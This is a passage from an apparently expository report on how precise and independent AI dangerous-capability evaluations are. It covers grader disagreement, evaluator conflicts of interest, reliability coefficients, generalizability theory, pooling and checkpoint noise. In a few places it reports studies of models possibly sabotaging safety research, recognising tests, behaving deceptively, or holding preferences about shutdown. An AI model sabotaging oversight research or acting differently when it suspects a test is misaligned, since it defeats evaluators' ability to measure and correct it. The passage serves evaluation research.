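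In the network's 2025 exercise, human graders and AI judges disagreed on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For example, some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The humans counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some AI judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. The human graders also sometimes disagreed with one another, for example over whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

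### The same data, different conclusions

Evaluators who agree on every grade can still reach different conclusions if they analyse the grades differently. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), the best-known measurement of this effect, comes from psychology. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds for darker-skinned players, to 2.93, almost three times the odds. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the difference. The teams had mostly made different but defensible choices, such as which other facts about a player to adjust for.

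No one seems to have run a study like this on the results of a dangerous-capability test. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, which shows that a single defensible choice can greatly change the result from one data set. Fogliato and colleagues found a smaller effect when they changed only how much evidence the judge needed to call something deceptive, keeping the same conversations and judge. The share of conversations judged free of deception rose from about 80% when the judge needed the least evidence to more than 90% when it needed the most.

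Mistakes in writing up the results can also change the conclusion. In the report on the network's hacking tests, the statistical analysis showed that Model E got worse as the temperature rose and Model F didn't, but the summary of key findings swaps the two models. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on all their scales, then interpret high harm scores as more harm. This doesn't affect the ICCs, but readers can't tell whether the psychiatrist who was strictest about the AI's limits thought the answers were the most harmful or the least. A second analyst with the original data could settle both questions quickly.

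### Who pays and who grants access

An evaluator who needs a developer's money or permission has a reason to avoid conclusions the developer won't like. Courts have long had a similar problem with expert witnesses. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, with differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations. The effect was larger on the assessment that left more to the expert's judgement.

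This was an experiment, so lawyers choosing experts who already agreed with them can't explain the difference. Real clients can also choose evaluators that way. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI testing to the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could look for an agency that would give them the rating they wanted. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite research on financial auditing that found the same tendency to favour the client. They add that an assessor may own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one.

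Nobody appears to have measured whether AI evaluators paid by developers report less danger than others testing the same model. The evidence so far is testimony. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that evaluators have told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, that they have to be careful because they want developers to let them back in. This is her second-hand account of what unnamed evaluators feel, and it doesn't show that any of them changed a finding.

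If there is such an effect, the forensic experiment suggests it is most likely to appear where evaluators use the most judgement. An automated score leaves little room for it. An evaluator who stops a day early when trying to elicit a capability, or who writes "limited evidence of" instead of "some evidence of", can soften a report without falsifying anything, and a reader would have no way to tell.

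Changing who pays evaluators would remove only part of the pressure on them. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay them from a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. But a government institute that takes no money from developers may still depend on them for access, which can vary. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research. They could read the full chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts) for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. This reasoning can reveal that a model suspects a test or is considering sabotage, so the team had a better chance of noticing either in Anthropic's models than in GPT-5.

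Adan and colleagues therefore set three conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods and publish their findings, be able to run and repeat the tests themselves, and have the means to continue over time. By that standard, an evaluator with complete editorial freedom but just four days of access is only partly independent.

Making evaluations compulsory would weaken a developer's power to exclude a critical evaluator, but Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. In September 2026 more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also suggested giving several groups the same access as the company's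 own safety staff. If two of those groups tested the same capability without consulting each other, their results would provide the first direct measurement of how much evaluators differ.

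## What can a single data set reveal about its own precision?

Until two groups test the same capability independently, evaluators have to estimate the precision of a result from the one data set they have. School examiners face the same problem, because a pupil who sits the same exam twice will remember the questions. For more than a century, they have dealt with it by treating one exam as several shorter exams taken on the same day.

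### Two half-tests from one test

Classical test theory, the statistical theory behind this idea, starts from a simple equation:

observed score = true score + random error

The true score is the average a model would get if an evaluator repeated the same test forever under the same conditions. It includes any bias in the test, so these methods can't detect that bias.

If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the two variances add up, and the reliability coefficient is

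reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

Nobody can observe the true scores. But if two tests measure the same thing equally well, and their errors are independent, whatever their scores have in common must come from the true scores. The correlation between their scores therefore equals the reliability of either test.

Suppose an evaluator has run 40 hacking tasks on a dozen models. She scores the odd-numbered and even-numbered tasks separately, so each model gets two scores, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.6. About 60% of the variation in the 20-task scores then reflects real differences between the models.

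The full test has twice as many tasks, so it is more reliable than either half. When she adds the halves together, each model's true score doubles, which quadruples the variance of the true scores. The errors partly cancel, so their variance only doubles. The true-score variance therefore rises from 0.6 to 2.4 and the error variance from 0.4 to 0.8, which gives the full test a reliability of 2.4 / 3.2 = 0.75. The Spearman-Brown formula does this calculation for a test of any length. The same formula predicted the benefit of averaging several psychiatrists' grades, but here tasks take the place of graders. By that formula, raising the reliability from 0.75 to 0.90 would take 120 tasks instead of 40.

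A dozen models is a small sample, though. A correlation of 0.6 among 12 models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.87, so the reliability of the full test could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.93. With only one model, the evaluator can't calculate this correlation.

Split halves can still be informative about a single model if the evaluator compares its results across test questions. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant text in a prompt changed the accuracy of eight models on individual questions. The affected questions differed almost completely from model to model. Noise could have caused this difference, because each estimate came from only 20 attempts with the extra text and 20 without. When the researchers split each model's attempts at random, the effects estimated from the two halves correlated at 0.73 on average on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge,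 and at 0.50 on the harder HLE. Even the lowest MMLU-Pro correlation, 0.60, implies a reliability of 0.75 for the full set of attempts after the Spearman-Brown correction. At that reliability, noise would shrink a real correlation of 0.30 between models only to about 0.22, so it can't fully explain why the correlations between models were near zero.

### From a coefficient to an error in points

Odd and even is an arbitrary way to split a test, and another split would give a slightly different coefficient. Cronbach's alpha avoids the choice, and is roughly the average over all possible splits. For *k* tasks,

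α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the task variances / variance of the total score)

A task's variance measures how much the models' results on that task differ. If results on different tasks are unrelated, the total score's variance equals the sum of the task variances, and alpha is zero. If models that solve one task tend to solve the others, the total score's variance exceeds that sum, and alpha rises. With 40 tasks, task variances that sum to 8, and a total-score variance of 32, alpha is 40/39 × (1 − 8/32), or about 0.77.

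For a release decision, an error in points is more useful than a coefficient. The standard error of measurement is

standard error of measurement = spread of observed scores × √(1 − reliability)

where the spread is the standard deviation. If the models' scores have a spread of 10 points and the reliability is 0.75, the standard error of measurement is 10 × √0.25, or 5 points. A 95% interval would then extend about 10 points either side of a model's score. Two models would have to differ by about 14 points before noise became an unlikely explanation.

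### Errors that both halves share

Comparing the two halves of a test can't reveal an error that affects the whole session, because both halves are run in that session with the same scaffold, computer and grading rule. Singapore's faulty arithmetic program, for example, would have misread answers to both odd- and even-numbered questions.

A shared error can even raise the coefficient. If a token limit cuts off the models that write long answers, those models will do badly in both halves. The halves will then agree more closely, and the calculation will count the effect of the limit as a real difference in ability. Related tasks cause a similar problem because an odd-even split will often put two exploits of the same flaw in different halves. The evaluator should therefore keep each family of tasks in one half.

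Both halves also come from the same form of the test. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, found that language models' answers to multiple-choice personality tests often have an alpha above 0.8. But results on alternative forms of the same test often agree poorly, because the models are sensitive to wording.

A very high alpha doesn't show what a test measures either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports alphas from 0.930 to 0.974 for its questionnaire. They barely changed when the researchers recalculated them on runs they hadn't used to choose the questions. Yet the researchers found that the models' descriptions of themselves didn't match their behaviour.

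### The coefficient depends on which models are compared

Suppose the standard error of measurement stays at 5 points, so the error variance is 25. If the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the reliability is (400 − 25) / 400, or 0.94. If the evaluator tests only leading models and the standard deviation is 6 points, the reliability is (36 − 25) / 36, or 0.31. Each model's score is equally precise in both cases. An evaluator could therefore raise the reliability coefficient by adding a few weak, old models to the comparison, without learning anything more about the new model.

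A capability threshold compares one model with a fixed line, so the developer needs the absolute error rather than the coefficient. The absolute error is the typical distance between the model's score and its average score across all the tasks, scaffolds and other conditions the developer cares about. An unusually hard set of tasks might lower every model's score by eight points, which would leave the ranking unchanged but could move a model from above the threshold to below it.

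Evaluators can estimate an absolute error for one model without comparing it with others. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the tasks, prompt wordings and repeated runs as samples from larger sets. It estimates how much each contributes to the variation in a score, and projects the standard error for other numbers of tasks, wordings and repeats. It recommends a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in actual use. More tasks, wordings and repeats all require extra calls to the model, so an evaluator can work out which combination gives the smallest error for a given budget.

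### Splitting the error by source

The method behind that calculation is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. Classical test theory has a single error term. Generalizability theory divides the variation in scores into variance components, one for each source, and predicts how reliable a different test design would be. For ranking models, the formula is

reliability = M / ( M + MT / n_tasks + MS / n_scaffolds + R / (n_tasks × n_scaffolds) )

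M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. MT is the model-by-task variance, which is large if different models are good at different tasks. MS is the model-by-scaffold variance, which is large if different models do best in different scaffolds. R is the remaining variance, including run-to-run noise. Any effect a scaffold has on all models equally is left out, because it can't change their order.

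Dividing by the number of tasks shrinks MT and R but doesn't affect MS. Suppose, in squared percentage points, that M is 100, MS is 100, MT is 500 and R is 1,000. The models typically differ by 10 points, and changing the scaffold typically moves a model by about 10 points relative to the others. The absolute error also includes three components that affect all models equally: 400 for tasks, 50 for scaffolds and 150 for combinations of the two.

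| Design | Runs per model | Ranking reliability | Typical absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks in one scaffold | 50 | 0.43 | 13.8 points |
| 200 tasks in one scaffold | 200 | 0.48 | 12.7 points |
| Unlimited tasks in one scaffold | Unlimited | 0.50 | 12.2 points |
| 50 tasks in each of four scaffolds | 200 | 0.71 | 7.8 points |

Quadrupling the number of tasks improves the result only slightly, but splitting the same 200 runs across four scaffolds improves it a great deal because that divides the model-by-scaffold variance by four.

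If an evaluator ran only the design in the top row, a split-half calculation would overstate the precision of the scores, giving a reliability of about 0.87 and a standard error of measurement of 5.5 points. With one scaffold, the calculation can't distinguish a model's ability from its fit with that scaffold, so it counts both as true score. Generalizability theory can't correct this from the same data, because it can separate only the factors that the evaluator varied.

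A component can also look negligible and still matter. In Gringras's scaffold experiment, the scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in individual answers, and 77.6% remained unexplained. Averaging 1,000 answers divides the unexplained part by 1,000, to less than 0.08%, but it doesn't reduce the scaffold's 0.5% if all the answers come from one scaffold.

### Reliable for systems, less so for models

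In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied generalizability theory to 22 benchmarks for AI agents. Nine came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two models. The other 13 came from the Harbor Index, a small collection of difficult tasks that they used to check the main pattern.

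They asked how reliably each of the nine leaderboard benchmarks ranks fixed combinations of a model and a scaffold, and how reliably it ranks the underlying models. For fixed combinations, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994. For underlying models, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Five of the nine show the contrast:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Fixed combinations | Underlying models | Underlying models, unlimited tasks |
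|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (web browsing) | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| GAIA (research with several tools) | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing scientific results) | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |

The same scores produce both sets of coefficients, but a model's good fit with a particular scaffold counts as a real advantage when ranking combinations of model and scaffold, and as error when ranking models alone. The benchmark with 45 tasks ranks the underlying models far more reliably than the two with about 300. Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise a benchmark's reliability for underlying models by at most 0.097, the gain on τ-bench Airline.

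Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models on the same tasks. The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. They are imprecise because every benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web, for example, ran from 0.004 to 0.577.

Using more kinds of benchmark helped much more than using more tasks of the same kind. For ranking models by their general ability as agents, a single benchmark has a projected reliability of about 0.44. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raises it to 0.75, because a model that happens to suit one benchmark no longer gets credit for general ability. Running all nine in full cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues project that 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144. Their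 average estimates imply that even unlimited benchmarks in a single scaffold would reach only about 0.82.

Results on four other benchmarks give the pooled estimates some support. The pooled ranking agreed with the models' results on those benchmarks better than a simple average of the nine scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46. But each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four differences was statistically significant on its own.

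The exact coefficients are somewhat uncertain. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark, and most benchmarks paired a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark, which is not a random sample of the scaffolds people use. The estimates also depend on the statistical method. The main analysis attributed 1% to 11% of the variation to differences in which tasks suit which models, while an alternative method attributed 40% to 57%. The leading models are also similar to one another, which lowers reliability even on a well-designed benchmark. The finding that more tasks can't remove scaffold error is more certain, because it follows from the formula whenever the model-by-scaffold variance isn't zero.

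None of the nine benchmarks tests a dangerous capability, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities face the same choice. If a developer will offer a model only inside its own product, the evaluator can test the model in that product and use the more favourable coefficient. If customers or attackers can build their own scaffolds, the claim has to cover the underlying model. Even then, generalizability theory estimates the model's average performance across scaffolds, not the best performance an attacker could get from it.

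Hardy and colleagues also calculated an absolute version of the coefficient, which counts shifts shared by all models as error. It was lower on all nine benchmarks and stayed near zero on several, even with more tasks. They conclude that the leaderboard data can't support reliable absolute scores, which are needed for comparing a model with a threshold. However, the absolute coefficient also falls when the models are similar to each other, so a developer would learn more from the absolute error in points.

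### How many prompt formats would be enough?

The form of the question can matter as much as the scaffold. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) measured eight models' apparent preferences about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations, using five prompt formats and repeating each measurement five times.

Of the variation between models' preferences, 87.6% depended on the prompt format, and only 12.4% would remain if the format changed. In simulated data with no format effect, the format-dependent share exceeded 36.5% only one time in twenty, so chance is a poor explanation for the observed share. With all five formats combined, the reliability coefficient was 0.348. Hung calculates that raising it to 0.80 would take about 38 formats, which matches the Spearman-Brown formula.

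Three of the eight models gave too many answers that couldn't be scored, so the main analysis covers only five. Hung also used only one deployment context, so the study can't show how much the context matters. A different context might reduce the 12.4% further.

### A safety score with a reliability between 0 and 0.88

Gringras calculated a generalizability coefficient for a composite safety score, which averages a model's results over four benchmarks and four setups (no scaffold and three scaffolds). The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The projected coefficient for 12 benchmarks and eight setups was 0.51. About 59% of the variation came from different models doing well on different benchmarks.

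The interval is this wide, despite the 60,112 scored answers, because the coefficient depends on how much the models really differ, and the analysis included only five models. (Gringras left out the sixth because it had no sycophancy results.) Five values drawn from a bell curve give very little information about its spread. Even if each value is exact, the 95% interval for the variance runs from about a third of the estimate to eight times as much as the estimate. More answers per model would make each model's score more precise, but the analysis would still include only five models.

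Gringras estimated the interval by drawing five models at random from the original five, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the coefficient for each of 10,000 draws. About 96% of draws include at least one model twice. The coefficient tends to be low when a draw leaves out the safest and least safe models, because the rest differ little, and high when it includes both. It was above 0.70 in 18.4% of the draws.

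Reasonable changes to the analysis also changed the estimate substantially. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include the sixth model, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions. All three intervals included zero.

The data are compatible with a coefficient of 0.879, which would be very good, so the estimate of 0.251 doesn't establish that the score is of little use for telling models apart, though a coefficient that low would normally suggest it. The zero at the bottom of the interval isn't strong evidence that the score is worthless either, because analysts usually set a variance estimate to zero when it comes out negative, which can happen when noise swamps a real difference. As Hung points out, a negative estimate means that the design couldn't separate the effect from noise, and the effect may still exist.

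Gringras concludes that developers shouldn't base a release decision on a single composite score. That is sensible if the developer has to show that the score is reliable, because these data don't show that. But they don't prove that composite scores are unreliable either. Even a coefficient of 0.879 would only mean that the score ranks models consistently. A developer would still need the absolute error to tell whether one model is safe enough.

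A study of 50 models would narrow the interval for the variance to between about 0.7 and 1.6 times the estimate. But there aren't 50 frontier models, so most of the sample would have to be older or weaker models, which would probably differ more from one another. That would raise the reliability coefficient without making the newest model's score any more precise.

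## What can other tests, other models and past errors reveal about a test's precision?

Splitting one data set in half can't reveal an error that affected the whole session. To find such an error, or at least guess its size, an evaluator has to look outside the session, at other instruments, other tests, related models, or past mistakes in similar measurements. An evaluator can do this without repeating the original test but has to make assumptions, and when they are wrong, the test often looks more precise than it is.

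### Timing a fuze that burns once

A fuze burns only once, so nobody can check how much a timer's readings vary by timing the same burn twice. In *On Estimating Precision of Measuring Instruments and Product Variability* (1948), the statistician Frank Grubbs estimated this variation by comparing the readings of several timers that had measured the same burns.

Each reading is the fuze's true burning time plus the timer's error. Subtracting timer B's reading from timer A's removes the true time and leaves only the difference between the two errors. If the errors are independent, their variances add up:

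Var(A − B) = error variance of A + error variance of B

With two timers, that is one equation with two unknowns. A third timer, C, adds two more equations and only one more unknown, so all three error variances can be worked out:

error variance of A = ½ × [Var(A − B) + Var(A − C) − Var(B − C)]

Suppose the readings are in hundredths of a second and, over many fuzes, Var(A − B) is 13, Var(A − C) is 20 and Var(B − C) is 25. The error variance of A is then (13 + 20 − 25) / 2 = 4. The same calculation gives 9 for B and 16 for C, so the timers' typical errors are 2, 3 and 4 hundredths of a second.

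An evaluator can apply the formula to transcripts instead of fuzes. Even if the model is no longer available, three graders can each score the same 200 transcripts once, and the formula will estimate how noisy each grader is. Three teams could also run the same 60 tasks on one model, with the tasks replacing the fuzes. One total score from each team isn't enough, because each pair of teams would then have only one difference between their scores, and a variance can't be calculated from one number.

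The method also needs many objects to give a precise estimate. With ten fuzes and normally distributed errors, the estimated variance for timer A would have a standard error of about 5.5, larger than the true value of 4. The estimate would be negative about a quarter of the time, even though a variance cannot be negative. With 100 fuzes, the standard error would fall to about 1.7.

Physicists who compare atomic clocks call this method the three-cornered hat. Vernotte and Lantz (2018), in *Three-Cornered Hat and Groslambert Covariance*, trace that use to 1974 and explain that the method can give negative estimates because it works by subtraction. They point out that after more than forty years nobody had a rigorous way to put confidence intervals on the results. *KLTS* (2019) proposed one.

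### Errors that the timers share

Comparing the three timers can't reveal an error they all share, because it cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. If a faulty switch starts all three late, by an amount that varies from fuze to fuze, the differences between their readings are the same as they would be with a working switch, and so are the estimates of precision. Likewise, if three graders rely on the same wrong answer key, comparing their grades won't reveal the errors it causes.

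Errors shared by only two timers do affect the results, but in a misleading way. Suppose B and C's errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the same factory made both. The variance of their difference drops from 25 to 5.8 (25 − 2 × 0.8 × 3 × 4). The formula now gives 13.6 for A, −0.6 for B and 6.4 for C. Timer A is still the most precise, but it looks like the least precise because B and C's errors tend to match, which keeps their readings closer to each other than to A's.

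Astronomers have tried to correct for correlated errors. In *A new approach to the assessment of stochastic errors*, Malkin (2013) compared nine catalogues of the positions of distant radio sources, using 703 sources common to all nine. To estimate how strongly the errors of two catalogues are correlated, he subtracted a third catalogue from both, correlated the two sets of differences, and averaged the result over every possible third catalogue. By his final estimates, the least precise catalogue had at least six times the random error of the most precise. The correction is imperfect because both sets of differences contain the third catalogue's errors, which can make two catalogues with unrelated errors look correlated.

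The same difficulty arises with AI judges. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems from Meta, for which five AI judges scored the same answers. The judges' average leniency differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. These differences wouldn't affect Grubbs's estimates, since adding a constant to all of a judge's scores leaves the variances unchanged, and Patel and colleagues remove them by estimating one severity value for each judge. But three of the five judges are Google models. If those three share habits, the judges from OpenAI and Anthropic will look noisier than they are, as timer A did. A single severity value also can't correct a judge that is lenient only towards its own company's models.

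Grubbs's formula also assumes that all the instruments use the same scale. A grader who gives only threes and fours on a five-point scale will differ from one who uses the full range, especially on the best and worst answers. Those differences come from real variation in quality, but the formula counts them as error.

### What a correlation with another test guarantees

An evaluator with only two tests can't solve Grubbs's equations, but the correlation between the tests still sets a minimum for the reliability of each. Random error weakens a correlation in a predictable way:

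observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

The true correlation can't exceed 1, and neither can the reliability of test 2. The observed correlation therefore can't exceed the square root of test 1's reliability, which means that

reliability of test 1 ≥ (observed correlation)²

Suppose an evaluator runs a costly simulated attack once on each of 12 models, and the scores correlate at 0.8 with the same models' scores on a cheap set of hacking questions. If the two tests' errors are independent, the simulated attack's reliability is at least 0.64. If its scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, its standard error of measurement is at most 10 × √(1 − 0.64), or 6 points. If the cheap test's reliability is known to be 0.9, the simulated attack's minimum reliability rises to 0.64 / 0.9, or 0.71.

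A low correlation between two tests is almost no evidence about the precision of either. A correlation of 0.2 implies only that each test's reliability is at least 0.04. The simulated attack might still be very precise and simply measure a different skill from the questions. Laboratory trials and written biology tests could easily have a low correlation for this reason.

A high correlation between two tests can be misleading if their errors aren't independent. If both tests use a scaffold that suits some models better than others, those models will do well on both, and the correlation will rise for a reason unrelated to ability. The evaluator should therefore choose a second test with a different scaffold, grader and authors, even though the correlation will probably be lower.

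The correlation is only an estimate. With 12 models, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.42 to 0.94, and squaring the lower end gives a lower bound on reliability of only about 0.17. This bound applies only to the group of models tested, because adding weak, old models to the comparison raises both the correlation and the reliability coefficient.

In the GIM study, the correlation between two judges' scores averaged 0.919. If the judges' errors are independent, a typical judge has a reliability of at least 0.84. That figure covers only the grading, because all five judges scored the same answers. A lucky answer would have raised every judge's score, so the correlation doesn't measure how much the scores would change if the models answered again.

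### Borrowing strength from earlier models

A new model is rarely a complete surprise. It usually has predecessors from the same developer, and evaluators have often given them the same test. A hierarchical model is a statistical model that uses such a group to improve the estimate for each member. It assumes that the members' true scores vary around a common average, and it pulls every observed score towards that average, an effect known as shrinkage or partial pooling. In its simplest form,

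pooled estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × group average

w = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance of own score)

The weight *w* is close to 1 when the new model has plenty of data or when the models in the group differ a lot. The textbook *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) adds that partial pooling fits the collected data slightly worse but predicts new data better.

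Suppose a developer's earlier models averaged 40% on a hacking test, with a standard deviation of 10 points between models, and the new model scores 70%.

| Runs of the new model | Weight on its own score | Pooled estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 50% | 34% to 66% |
| 40 | 0.66 | 60% | 48% to 71% |
| 100 | 0.83 | 65% | 57% to 73% |

With ten runs, the score alone has a standard error of 14.5 points. Pooling reduces the uncertainty to about 8 points, roughly what tripling the number of runs would achieve. This improves the estimate for a typical member of the group, because a score 30 points above the average is probably partly due to luck.

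But the new model may really be that much better. If its true success rate is 70%, the pooled estimate from ten runs is 20 points too low, and its interval doesn't include the true rate. Pooling works well for most models but fails when a model differs sharply from earlier ones, which is the case a safety evaluator most needs to catch. A report should therefore also give the unpooled score and treat a large gap between the two as a reason to collect more data.

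*Slamming the sham* (2019), a paper on experiments with noisy control groups, describes how pooling can bias estimates. If the true effects follow a trend and the statistical model assumes there is none, the estimates will be too high at the low end and too low at the high end. The bias is serious only when the data are noisy enough for pooling to matter and the statistical model omits a strong pattern. Dangerous-capability tests of successive AI models often meet both conditions, since the tests are small and each generation tends to score higher than the last.

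The obvious remedy is to pull the new score towards a trend line instead of a flat average. If the line through the earlier models predicts 60% for a model released now, a score of 70% is less surprising and the pooled estimate rises. The trend line also helps estimate the test's precision. If earlier models' scores scatter around a smooth line with a standard deviation of 5 points, the test's random error is probably no larger than that, because the scatter includes both the error and the models' real departures from the trend. The scatter doesn't reveal errors that affect all the models equally, since these move the whole line up or down. And if ability jumps suddenly above the trend, the pooled estimate will still be too low.

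### The British institute's version

UK AISI has built software for this kind of analysis, described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It is designed partly for tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, because a single attempt at some agent tasks can cost hundreds of dollars. The software can pool results across models, subjects, tasks and repeated attempts at the same time. Hong and colleagues similarly pooled results from the five laboratory tasks in their uplift trial.

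In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. A simple average over all the questions would be about 78%, because there are more than five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is roughly midway between the two subjects' rates, with a wide interval, because two subjects give little information about how Claude would do in a third.

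The same example shows how much the assumptions could matter in a small test. Before any data are added, the statistical model includes an assumption that the subjects differ very little, typically by no more than two or three percentage points for a success rate near 50%. The real gap was 37 points, and more than 8,000 answers were easily enough to outweigh the assumption. With ten answers per subject, the same assumption would have made the two estimates almost equal. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking beforehand what results such assumptions imply, and argue that stating them openly at least lets others criticise them.

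One proposed rule, that two models perform equally well if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, seems unsafe. Suppose one model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, with an interval from 11% to 61%, and another succeeds in 500 of 1,000, with an interval from 47% to 53%. The models count as equal under this rule, but the first could easily have a true success rate of 20%. The less data an evaluator collects on the first model, the wider its interval becomes and the more likely the two are to count as equal. To show that models are equivalent, an evaluator should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check that the interval for the difference excludes any difference that large.

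*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the same software, compared hierarchical models with three simpler methods. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap, a method that resamples whole groups of tasks. Stability is useful but doesn't guarantee accuracy. A pooled estimate is stable partly because the model pulls it toward the group's average, and it would be just as stable if the group were the wrong one.

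### Scores from neighbouring checkpoints

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Checkpoints saved close together should have almost the same ability, so if their test scores differ noticeably, most of the difference is probably noise. A developer can therefore get a rough measure of a test's precision by running it once on each of several late checkpoints, without retraining the model.

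Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied this in open models. Over the last 30 checkpoints of training, the scores of models with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) varied by 1.7 percentage points on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. To see whether this variation also reflected other sources of noise, the team trained 20 more models of that size, ten with different random starting values and ten with the training data in a different order. Benchmarks that varied a lot between late checkpoints also varied a lot between these separately trained models (R² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order). Comparing late checkpoints, which requires no extra training, can therefore substitute for training a frontier model many times, which few developers could afford.

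The noise figure is most useful alongside signal, Heineman and colleagues' term for how far apart different models' scores are. The ratio of signal to noise predicted fairly well whether a benchmark's ranking of small models would hold for larger ones (a correlation of 0.79), but neither figure did so alone. A test with two points of noise can reliably separate models that are 20 points apart, but not models that are one point apart.

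If the model is still improving, the spread of the checkpoints' scores will count some of the improvement as noise. An evaluator can reduce this problem by using the changes from one checkpoint to the next:

noise variance ≈ ½ × average of the squared changes

Suppose five successive checkpoints score 40, 44, 43, 47 and 46. Their ordinary standard deviation is 2.7 points. The changes from one checkpoint to the next are 4, −1, 4 and −1, and their average square is 8.5. Half of that is the noise variance, 4.25, which gives a typical error of about 2.1 points. With only four changes, this estimate is rough but still useful.

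This method works only if ability changes slowly between checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues studied knowledge, mathematics and coding in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Refusals and other trained behaviour may change abruptly after a new round of safety training, and that would be a real change rather than noise. UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which finished its simulated attack in 3 and 6 of 10 runs, and that difference could also be either real or noise. All the checkpoints also face the same tasks, scaffold and grader, so the method can't detect errors they cause.

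### How often stated uncertainties prove too small

Comparing current results cannot reveal some errors, because nobody has thought of them yet. The only evidence about their likely size comes from older measurements that someone later improved.

Physics has the longest record. Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (1986) examined past measurements and recommended values of constants such as the speed of light, and found that the stated uncertainties were consistently too small. Their surprise index is the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 stated standard deviations from the old value. It should be about 2% if the old uncertainties were right and the new measurements were much more precise. It was between about 10% and 40%, according to Hammitt and Shlyakhter's *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (1999).

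Agreement between laboratories didn't prevent these surprises. Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below the modern one. The official values of the Planck constant, a basic quantity in quantum physics, have also jumped several times since 1941. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, shows that the error bars of some successive values, such as those from 1950 and 1952, don't overlap. A single gap could be chance, since error bars of one standard deviation on two independent measurements of equal precision fail to overlap about 16% of the time, but Grégis considers the gaps too large and too frequent for that.

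The problem extends beyond a few famous constants. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics, chemistry and toxicology. Under a normal distribution, two results should differ by more than five standard deviations about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Bailey found such disagreements up to 100,000 times more often. Medical researchers estimated their uncertainties about as well as physicists did, so there is little reason to expect AI evaluators, whose field is much younger, to do better.

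### Faults found in AI tests after use

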